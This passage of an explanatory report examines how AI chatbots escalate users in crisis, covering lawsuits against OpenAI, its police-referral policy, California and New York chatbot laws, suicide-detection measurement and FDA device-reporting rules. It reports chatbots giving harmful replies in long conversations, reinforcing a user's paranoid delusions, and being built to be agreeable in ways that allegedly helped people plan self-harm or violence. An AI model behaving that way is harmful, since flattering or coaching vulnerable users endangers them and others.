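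Both sides could be right about what the software did, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give harmful replies in between. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That makes the family's account more plausible but doesn't show what happened in this case.

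OpenAI cites the hundred referrals in its defence, but they are also a reason for concern. Although one referral may follow an ambiguous remark, dozens to the same person suggest that the danger has lasted and that referrals alone are not resolving it. A product could count referrals and bring in a human reviewer after the third or fourth. Such a trigger would take little work to build, though someone would have to check how many false alarms it raised.

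Sophie Rottenberg's case has fewer disputed facts because her parents gave NPR her whole ChatGPT log, nearly 1,800 pages, and chose not to sue. She was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst. In autumn 2024, she used a prompt she found online to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She also used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, and to ask about psychiatric drugs and doses. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her for sharing them and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, a list of trusted people to call, and 988, the US crisis line. She died in February 2025, and nobody knows whether she had called 988.

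She already had a human therapist, but her therapist, parents and best friend did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended a kind of help she was already getting, but her therapist needed to know what she had told the chatbot. An arrangement like Grow Therapy's, which alerts the therapist, could have passed this on. A general chatbot would need the user to name her therapist and give permission to contact them.

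Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot Sophie would have shown more of her distress to the people around her, and might be alive. That is possible, but the log isn't enough to establish it, because some people tell nobody even without a chatbot. OpenAI told NPR that it now trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs and point users to help.

ChatGPT could not have alerted a relative in either case, because OpenAI had not yet launched Trusted Contact or its alerts to parents. The parental alerts might have helped Raine if he had linked his account to a parent's, and Trusted Contact might have helped Rottenberg if she had been willing to name someone.

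### Why OpenAI reports threats to others but not suicide risk

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may refer it to the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same position a week later.

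OpenAI soon made an exception for minors. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, the company would first try to reach the parents of a child in distress, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

The distinction seems to hold for adults, but a later statement from OpenAI leaves some doubt. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company wrote that it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others, where the earlier policy had said only that it may. For people at risk of suicide, the statement describes crisis resources, alerts to parents and the coming Trusted Contact feature. It neither repeats nor withdraws the promise not to call the police about them.

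There is a good argument for treating the two dangers differently. Someone a user plans to attack has not agreed to the risk and usually doesn't know about it, so the user's privacy should count for less. In a suicidal crisis, the user is the person at risk, and she may lose her privacy and her trust in the chatbot if police arrive at her door.

But some users are a danger to both themselves and others. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight other people and herself. Edelson also represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son allegedly killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions for months. A reviewer who sees suicidal thoughts should therefore check for threats to others before choosing the more private route. The policy also means that nobody is told about many adults at risk of suicide. In some places, a mobile crisis team of mental health workers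 can visit instead of the police, but OpenAI's statements do not discuss that option.

Eight US states took OpenAI to court in October 2026, the Indian Express reports. Their attorneys general claim that the chatbot coached people, some of them teenagers, in harming themselves or others. They say the company designed the chatbot to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that its agreeableness reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence. Their case is mainly about how the chatbot behaves, so a company that reported every threat to the police would still have to answer it.

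### Whether companies should report more

British Columbia argues that OpenAI had a duty to warn, and relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In that case, a patient had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient seriously endangers someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma points out that no court has yet applied this duty to an AI company.

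The comparison with *Tarasoff* is strongest when the company has read the conversation. By June 2025, OpenAI's staff had looked at this user's account and discussed contacting the police, so they were no longer like a telephone company that carries calls without listening. The comparison is weaker in that a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge what he means, while a reviewer sees text from a stranger who might be writing fiction. *Tarasoff* also involved one identifiable victim to protect.

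*Tarasoff* also shows how a report can fail. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman. A report to the police leaves the next step to them, so it protects people only if they can find out more and have the power to act.

The province's other claims include negligent undertaking, which means promising to protect people and then doing so carelessly. Sharma notes that the province would have to show the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's August 2025 statement came two months after the ban, so nobody could have relied on it in June. If this claim succeeds, it could encourage companies to promise less or to look for fewer threats.

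OpenAI's privacy terms allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the choice to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants a legal requirement to report violent threats, which some bills would create.

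The evidence that more reporting would save lives comes almost entirely from individual tragedies. The Southport Inquiry reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which AI had assisted attackers, and heard that such attacks had killed more than 70 people. These cases show that the danger is real, but not how many of the deaths a reporting duty could have prevented, because a company can report only the users it has noticed. Cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which staff considered making a report and decided against it, are the most useful for answering that question.

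Opponents of wider reporting worry that it would produce too many false alarms. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that British police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister was openly sceptical. The claim is weak evidence against reporting plans for an attack, because hate speech is a much broader category and YouTube did not say how many cases would interest the police.

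Companies can make reports in large numbers when there is an organisation to receive them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes suspected child sexual exploitation cases to the police. That is about 300 times its rate of referrals for violence. The comparison has limits, because an abusive image is illegal in itself and software can match it against known images, whereas somebody has to interpret a conversation about violence. A similar clearing house for threats, staffed by threat-assessment specialists, could still spare police from sorting weak reports and decide which cases reach them, instead of leaving that decision to a company worried about its reputation.

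Fear of surveillance may also discourage people from confiding in chatbots. This is plausible because fear of detention already keeps some people from calling helplines. The journalist Al-Sibai reported that many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviews chats and may call the police. Anger online does not show that people confide less, but OpenAI could check whether users' disclosures fell after the announcement. Reporting users to the police could also reduce the number of threats the company sees, if it leads dangerous users to hide their plans or move to an unmonitored chatbot.

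Police visits can injure or traumatise people, which is a strong reason for caution, but OpenAI's referral figures do not measure how often this happens. Under the threshold formula, a possible mass shooting justifies a report at a lower probability than a threat to one person does, if the report has a real chance of preventing the shooting. On the evidence so far, there is a reasonable case for requiring companies to have specialists outside the business side assess serious threats to others, and to record their reasons when they do not report one. The case for automatic reports to the police is much weaker, especially for suicide risk.

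Nobody can know whether a call to police in June 2025 would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* reports that police had previously seized guns from the shooter over concerns about her mental health, though it is a weak source for such an important point. If this is true, officers might have taken a report more seriously because they could have connected it with what they already knew. But it would also mean that an earlier intervention had not stopped her from attacking eight people, and the effect of a new one would have had to last eight months.

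Cases like these come to public attention because someone died. If OpenAI reported a user and the police talked him out of an attack, there may be no lawsuit or news story, so these cases can't show how often escalation succeeds. Police forces could help by recording, for each referral, whether they found the person, whether there was a weapon or a plan, and whether the visit did any harm. Researchers could then compare the users OpenAI narrowly decided to report with those it narrowly decided not to. Attacks are too rare for this comparison to show quickly whether reports prevent them, but it could show sooner whether the police are finding real plans among reported users and whether the company is failing to report users with similar plans.

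## Rules for consumer and companion chatbots

In the United States, states have led on regulating companion chatbots, and California and New York have gone furthest. Both require companies to refer users in crisis to outside help. California's two laws and New York's first law do not require a person to read a flagged conversation.

### What California requires for every user

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The Senate passed it 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill.

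SB 243 covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it. *AB 1988* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, concludes that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. But a California Legislature analysis written while SB 243 was pending contrasted those models with apps sold as companions, such as Replika, so a company could still argue in court that its general-purpose model is not a companion chatbot.

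Besides customer-service bots, the law excludes tools for productivity or technical help, smart speakers that don't build a relationship with the user, and video-game characters that can't discuss anything outside the game. Ruth's pharmacy chatbot is therefore exempt. Even if it were covered, her chest pain wouldn't trigger the crisis rules, which apply only to suicide and self-harm.

An operator may let its chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The operator must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companion chatbots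 may not suit some minors.

SB 243 requires a referral notice but not escalation. It sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't cover what happens if the user ignores it.

From 1 July 2027, each operator must also send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from it online. The report must contain:

- the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year
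- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user.

The report may contain only these items and no personal information. The restriction probably exists to protect privacy, but it also excludes anonymous figures such as an estimate of missed cases. A company that has such an estimate would have to publish it elsewhere.

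According to another California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to count the interactions in which they detected suicidal thoughts and the times the chatbot raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits. The state could have compared the first count with the number of referrals and asked why some users received no notice.

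Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law names no agency to enforce it, and it gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no power to check the figures. It also leaves other legal claims intact, so families can still sue over a death under ordinary liability law.

### What Adam's Law adds for children

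In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows users under 18 must have a documented crisis protocol for them, with timely referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or another crisis line, or do both. If it notifies a parent, it must do so as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so.

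A press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla describes notice to a parent as a requirement, but the legislation makes it optional until the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent if practicable. Before that point, an operator with a button for calling 988 can comply without telling anyone about the danger.

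The record-keeping rule also gives companies a small incentive to rely on the button, which leaves less evidence and informs fewer people. An operator that notifies a parent of a threat must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, but one that relies on the button has to do so only if it learns of a death or serious self-harm.

The button has advantages. It could put the child in touch with a trained counsellor within minutes, and some children are in danger from their parents. Adam's Law excuses an operator from notifying a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Someone would probably have to read the conversation to judge that risk, but the law doesn't require a human reviewer.

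The threshold closely resembles the one that kept OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and it has a similar weakness, because a child who has had suicidal thoughts for months may give no sign that an attempt is close. Operators are free to alert parents earlier and would be wise to do so.

Some of the law's default settings could make such alerts more common. The chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, send push notifications, or let a child chat for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a teenager who wants more time has a reason to link accounts. Under OpenAI's earlier arrangement, teenagers with something to hide had good reason not to link them. Some will pretend to be adults instead, so the law also requires operators either to determine users' ages or to apply the children's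 protections to everyone.

The time limits may also reduce the risk that safeguards weaken in long conversations. The law addresses this risk by allowing memory for users aged 16 and over only if there are controls against the "degradation" of safety measures.

Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must summarise their test results and name the public benchmarks they consulted. If they used only public benchmarks, they must explain why they ran no other tests. These requirements are sensible because updates can make a chatbot worse in some respects, but the law sets no minimum score.

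Operators must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, first by January 2028 and then every two years. These tests could expose a weakness, since NPR's reporters had trouble finding Trusted Contact. But the requirement covers only products open to children, and adults need to find such features too.

An operator needs its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. The auditor has to describe how the operator tested whether its protections work, so a detector's miss rate could appear in the audit. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general can request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

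Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. According to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a start-up group complained that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on small companies. The exemption partly addresses this complaint. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its products are, and the exemption probably covers many specialist companion apps.

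Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if a violation is negligent and $15,000 if it is intentional. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over failures in the crisis protocol and most of the other protections.

The timetable appears to leave a gap in protections for known minors. SB 1119 removes SB 243's duties towards them, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexual content. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July. Operators would therefore have neither the old duties nor most of the new ones for six months, although the crisis protocol for all users would still apply.

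### The California bill that would have required a human reviewer

AB 1988, by Assembly member Gail Pellerin, would have put a person in charge of the case, which neither California law does. Its first version only required the chatbot to stop responding for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated a statement about harming themselves or others. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that an April 2026 amendment replaced that pause with human review.

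Under the amended bill, the first such statement would trigger a warning and a referral to 988. A second within 72 hours would pause the conversation until a human moderator had read the messages in context, decided what to do under the company's published policy, and recorded the reasons. Options under the policy could include ending the pause, closing the account, or notifying a contact or the authorities.

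The bill set no deadline for the review and no qualifications for the moderator. On a busy night, a user who badly needed help could have lost access to the chatbot for hours, with only the crisis number on the screen. A person who made one clear statement and then went quiet would never have reached a reviewer. After the first warning, users might also have learned to avoid saying anything that would end the conversation.

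Human review alone would not have prevented the failure at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account. But the duty to record reasons could have helped afterwards by showing whether the reviewers had recommended reporting the account and who decided against it.

The bill's most useful provision would have required operators, from 2028, to report each year every statement they detected, how long each pause lasted, and how they responded. Since a pause could end only after human review, its length would have set an upper limit on how long the user waited for a reviewer. No company whose records are public has disclosed that figure.

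A mental health charity sponsored AB 1988, and family doctors supported it. A broadband industry group objected to the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, which was the same as SB 243's, and preferred New York's narrower one. The Assembly passed the bill, but its author cancelled three Senate hearings in June. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the session ended on 31 August, so AB 1988 has almost certainly lapsed. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that another bill on children and companion chatbots went to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August, at Padilla's request.

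### New York and other states

AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces New York's first AI companion law, which dates from May 2025. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so a chatbot that never asks about emotions unprompted is not covered, even if users regularly confide in it.

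For the systems it does cover, New York's law addresses detection more directly than California's. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm. The law also gives little guidance on what is "reasonable" beyond making the referral. Operators must remind all users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human. The law doesn't require operators to publish their protocol or report any figures.

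A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that the law's definition is broad enough to include chatbots not designed or marketed as companions. Health companies therefore need to check whether the law covers their patient-facing tools.

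| Law | Trigger | Required response | Reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Yearly count of referral notices, plus protocols, from July 2027 | Injured people can sue |
| California SB 1119 | The operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm | Alert to a linked parent or direct connection to a crisis line | Audit summaries to the attorney general | Prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |
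| New York, 2025 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Detection and referral to a crisis service | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 | A user is under 18, or the company hasn't confirmed that they are an adult | No "unsafe" companion features | The public can send complaints to the attorney general | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California AB 1988 (not enacted) | A user twice expresses intent to harm themselves or others within 72 hours | Pause until a person reviews the case | Yearly record of detections, pauses and actions | Injured people could have sued |

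The figure for penalties under New York's second law comes from Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*.

Two of New York's bans on chatbot features could make it harder to notice a child in danger. According to Legal 500, a chatbot must not use what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in an earlier session. It also must not ask about the minor's emotions beyond what it needs to answer the prompt. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating, and on Wednesday that she feels faint. A chatbot that can't use Monday's message may suggest drinking water without considering that she could be faint from not eating.

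The rule against drawing on old disclosures has a good purpose, since a chatbot can exploit them to deepen a child's attachment. A company might be able to comply by letting a separate safety monitor, but not the model that writes the replies, read the history. Whether the law permits this may depend on how the attorney general interprets the law. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, said several of the banned categories are broadly worded or undefined. The state could remove much of the doubt by confirming that a chatbot may ask a child directly about suicide when it detects a warning sign.

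Nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the same non-profit. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits, as California does. Most of the laws require operators to report the total number of referrals to a state agency or publish it. None sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

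Differences in the laws' wording affect detection. Oregon's law also covers a user's intent to self-harm, which software may have to infer from indirect signs. Connecticut's will require operators to respond using "clinical best practices and expertise". A company operating nationally may find it simplest to build one system that meets the strictest version of each rule, although New York's limits on memory and emotional questions could make that difficult.

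### What counts as evidence-based detection

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. Several other states have similar requirements. Hanson argues that these requirements leave companies unsure how to comply, because no scalable, highly accurate and universally validated method exists for predicting suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings.

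Clinicians have established ways to ask about suicidal thoughts. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, includes a question on how often in the past two weeks a person has thought about self-harm or being better off dead. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale uses a series of questions to distinguish between a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, intent, plans and past attempts.

These scales do not transfer easily to chat logs because they depend on asking everyone the same questions. A clinician learns something even when a patient answers "not at all", whereas a log containing only a recipe request has no answer either way. An AI could guess the user's answers from the log, but that guess would be a new measurement that needs its own validation, even if the questionnaire has already been validated.

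A chatbot could instead ask the questions itself when it detects a warning sign. This would be closer to the method clinicians have tested, though people may answer software differently than they would answer a nurse. If it asked every user, the questions would soon become tiresome and many people would stop answering honestly.

Hanson also discusses ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer brief surveys several times a day about how they feel. It captures changes that a single questionnaire would miss, but only in people who keep responding, and response rates vary between groups and study designs. It would suit a wellness app with committed users better than a general chatbot.

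The California law refers to measuring suicidal thoughts and does not require companies to predict suicide, so part of the objection is overstated. Companies can test how well a detector recognises clear statements, as the US telehealth network did with its crisis detector.

The objection is much stronger for passive thoughts of suicide, in which a person thinks about death without describing a plan. Hanson cites a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately but didn't say how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Experts may disagree about such a message, so a company can't count the detector's errors against an obvious right answer.

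The scope of the California requirement is also unclear. It appears in the section on yearly reports, but those reports no longer include any measure of suicidal thoughts, because the legislature dropped the count of detected cases. A company could therefore argue that the requirement has little practical effect. An injured user could reply that it must cover the detector that triggers the referral notice, since otherwise it would mean almost nothing. The user's reading makes more sense of the text, but a court may have to decide.

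A company could reasonably comply by having clinicians label a sample of the product's own conversations, including many that the detector did not flag, and comparing their labels with the detector's results. This would measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity among the product's own users. Slingshot AI partly did this in its audit of Ash. A company that only cited published research about a clinical scale would have much weaker evidence.

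Better detection also requires companies to handle more sensitive data. Hanson notes that a conclusion about a user's mental state can count as health data under privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut, even if the user never disclosed that state. Removing personal details from training conversations can also remove context the detector needs. If users can withdraw consent to the use of their data, as a Vermont measure allows, the people most at risk may be missing from the training set.

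This conflict gives companies little excuse for not measuring how well their detectors work. A company needs far fewer conversations to test a detector than to train one, and it can publish the error rates without revealing anything about individuals. Hanson suggests that human reviewers could evaluate cases the models may miss, and that lawmakers should clarify when companies that try to protect both safety and privacy are safe from liability. Companies should receive any such protection only if they have reviewers read a sample of unflagged conversations.

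### What the reported numbers will reveal

Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide, and each company sends one referral notice to every user its detector flags. Company A's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Company B's has 25% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to users at risk | 1,350 | 375 |
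| Notices to other users | about 999 | about 1,997 |
| Total reported to California | about 2,349 | about 2,372 |
| Users at risk who get no notice | 150 | 1,125 |

Company B misses more than seven times as many people, yet both companies would report almost the same number to the state. Hanson expects companies to have trouble reporting accurately because their models miss passive suicidal thoughts. Software can log each notice, so the count of notices can still be exact, though it would be wrong as a count of people in danger.

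The count also doesn't show how many different users received notices. A hundred notices could mean that the system referred a hundred people, or one person repeatedly, as OpenAI says happened with Adam Raine.

Companies could also count crisis notices differently. SB 243 doesn't specify whether to include users outside California, or whether a crisis number in the chatbot's reply counts the same as a separate banner. One company might log a new notice each time the banner appears, and another only once per conversation. Unless the Office of Suicide Prevention gets companies to agree on a method, readers won't be able to compare their counts.

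Publishing the count might discourage good detection. A company that lowers its threshold for showing the notice will report more notices, and journalists may take the increase as a sign that its chatbot is making people suicidal. A company worried about lawsuits could instead show the notice at the slightest hint of sadness, until users learn to ignore it. Readers can't tell from the count alone which of these is happening.

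The referral count still has some uses. If a large service reports almost no referrals, either its detector is failing or its counting method is unusual. If the same company's count falls by half after an update while its user numbers stay steady, someone should find out why. Journalists and researchers could investigate either case, even though SB 243 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no power to do so.

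The published protocols may be more useful than the count because outsiders can test them. If a company promises to show a crisis hotline number whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, researchers can check this with simulated users after each update. A company whose chatbot regularly broke its published protocol would struggle to convince a court that it was maintaining one.

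## United States rules for health uses

In the United States, the duties for a health chatbot depend mainly on its purpose and who uses it. If a chatbot fails to recognise a heart attack, a hospital may have to report the harm within ten working days, while the maker of a wellness app may have no government-enforced duty to report it.

### Medical device, decision support or wellness product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Federal law makes exceptions for some software that supports clinicians' decisions and some that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA revised its guidance on both exceptions in January 2026. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency did so without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes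 of this size. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows companies what the agency intends to enforce.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that software must meet to count as decision support and escape regulation as a device:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
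- It gives recommendations to a health professional and leaves the judgement to them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that gives recommendations to patients fails the third condition, so the FDA considers it a device. The agency may still choose not to enforce its requirements for some patient tools it regards as low-risk.

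Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. For example, a program that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts a nurse is a device. But at a town hall in March, FDA officials said that an alert could qualify as decision support if the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for it. Similarly, they said that a large language model can qualify if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations (town hall transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

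The exception for healthy living depends on the maker's claims as well as the risk. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a maker may claim that its app helps people manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The maker may also say that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

| Chatbot | Probable status | A change that would alter it |
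|---|---|---|
| A coach that teaches breathing exercises for stress | General wellness product | The company claims that it treats an anxiety disorder |
| A tool that gives doctors possible causes of long-standing back pain, with its sources | Decision support, not a device | It advises on back pain after an accident, when treatment may be urgent |
| A symptom checker that tells patients whether chest pain needs an ambulance | Medical device | It only books appointments and gives no advice on symptoms |

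A company can't avoid regulation just by adding a disclaimer, because the FDA also looks at a wellness product's advertising, user interface and functions. But wording still matters a great deal. Even if two apps have nearly identical conversations with anxious users, the FDA could regulate the one marketed as treatment and not the one marketed as a way to relax.

The fourth condition for decision support also assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation will catch its errors, which the experiments on reviewers call into question. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had about 12 minutes for each case and could ignore the AI, but its planted errors still misled them. The FDA asks whether software lets a clinician review a recommendation but doesn't ask how often clinicians catch a bad one. It says developers may need to test this with users, but officials at the town hall had no specific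 recommendations for the tests.

### What a wellness app may say in an emergency

When a reading falls outside the normal range for wellness use, a wellness product may tell the user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. The notice can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment, and the product can't provide continuing alerts for managing a disease. The FDA also says that a product is no longer a wellness product if it prompts the user to take a specific clinical action.

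These limits could discourage good escalation. A product can say "Consider speaking to a professional" and stay well within them. Someone with chest pain needs a stronger message, such as "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now", but that message names a condition and tells the user what to do. A cautious company might choose the weaker message to protect its product's status.

The FDA seems to have written the limits with wearable sensors in mind, and it probably wouldn't take action against an app for telling someone to call an ambulance. It lists as a wellness product a diet app that alerts a relative or health provider to unhealthy eating, so involving another person does not by itself turn an app into a device. The agency could remove the doubt by stating that emergency referrals don't make an app a device either.

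The FDA doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with the rules for medical devices, including the duty to report injuries. It says that being covered by this policy doesn't mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

### Who must report harm

The rules for reporting harm from medical devices are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient treatment or diagnostic centres.

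A user facility must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply* sets a limit of ten work days for each report. A serious injury is one that is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

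The facility's duty to report begins when it has information "from any source" that reasonably suggests the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, even without proof, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. A contribution can include poor design, inadequate labelling or a mistake by the user, so a hospital can't withhold a report on the grounds that the patient described his symptoms badly.

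A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 calendar days. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. User facilities do not have to report such malfunctions.

The reporting period also starts differently for facilities and manufacturers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 803*), a facility is considered aware once its medical staff have the information, whereas a manufacturer is considered aware once any of its employees does. A hospital IT worker finding a dangerous reply in the chat log therefore doesn't start the hospital's reporting period, but a support agent at the software company hearing about it can start the company's.

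These rules don't cover doctors' offices, which the definition of a user facility excludes, or people who use an app at home, although those people may report a problem voluntarily. Ruth's pharmacy isn't on the list of user facilities either. If its chatbot is a device, the software firm must still report a serious injury that it learns about, but Part 803 doesn't require the pharmacy to tell the firm about the injury.

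### One missed heart attack, deadline by deadline

Suppose a hospital's outpatient centre uses an AI assistant that advises patients how urgently they need care. On Monday 1 March 2027, Leon, who is 58, asks it to move his appointment and mentions tightness in his chest. The assistant offers him an appointment on Thursday and does not mention the tightness. On Monday night he has a heart attack, which he survives with permanent damage to his heart. On Wednesday 3 March, a nurse reads the conversation and realises that the assistant should have sent him to an emergency department.

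The assistant is a device because it gives patients recommendations about their symptoms. The nurse is a member of the medical staff, so the hospital became aware on 3 March. It is enough that the missed warning may have contributed to the damage. The hospital doesn't have to show that Leon would have recovered fully if he had gone to hospital sooner.

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
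|---|---|---|---|
| Leon has a serious injury | Hospital | Manufacturer | 17 March |
| If Leon had died instead | Hospital | FDA and manufacturer | 17 March |
| The manufacturer first hears of the case on 17 March | Manufacturer | FDA | 16 April |
| The manufacturer learns on 22 March that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | Manufacturer | FDA | 29 March |
| The hospital summarises its reports for 2027 | Hospital | FDA | 1 January 2028 |

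The five-day rule in the fourth row comes from eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*. It could easily apply here, because the same fault may be affecting patients at every hospital that uses the assistant. MedDeviceGuide, an unofficial guide to the regulations, gives the date for the hospital's annual summary.

Meeting these reporting deadlines does not protect the next patient. The hospital could report as late as 17 March, and the manufacturer as late as 16 April, without missing a deadline. The hospital should phone the manufacturer on 3 March and have someone check new conversations for similar symptoms until the fault is fixed.

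The duties shrink if the facts change slightly. If Leon's wife had driven him to the hospital in time to prevent any injury, the hospital would have nothing to report. The manufacturer might have to report a malfunction, but it could dispute that there was one. If it had advertised a sensitivity of 90% for its detector, it could argue that the product performs as intended when it misses one emergency in ten. The rules for devices whose output is clearly right or wrong don't easily settle that argument.

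If Leon had sent the same message to an assistant at a private doctor's office and received the same useless reply, the doctor would have had no duty to tell anyone about his heart attack. And if he had had the same exchange with a hospital assistant meant only for booking appointments, the assistant probably wouldn't have been a device, so neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would have had to report the heart attack under Part 803.

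### What the FDA's database leaves out

The FDA publishes reports about devices in a database called MAUDE. Two studies of the database suggest it is a poor guide to harm from AI, although most of the devices they covered were older products, not chatbots.

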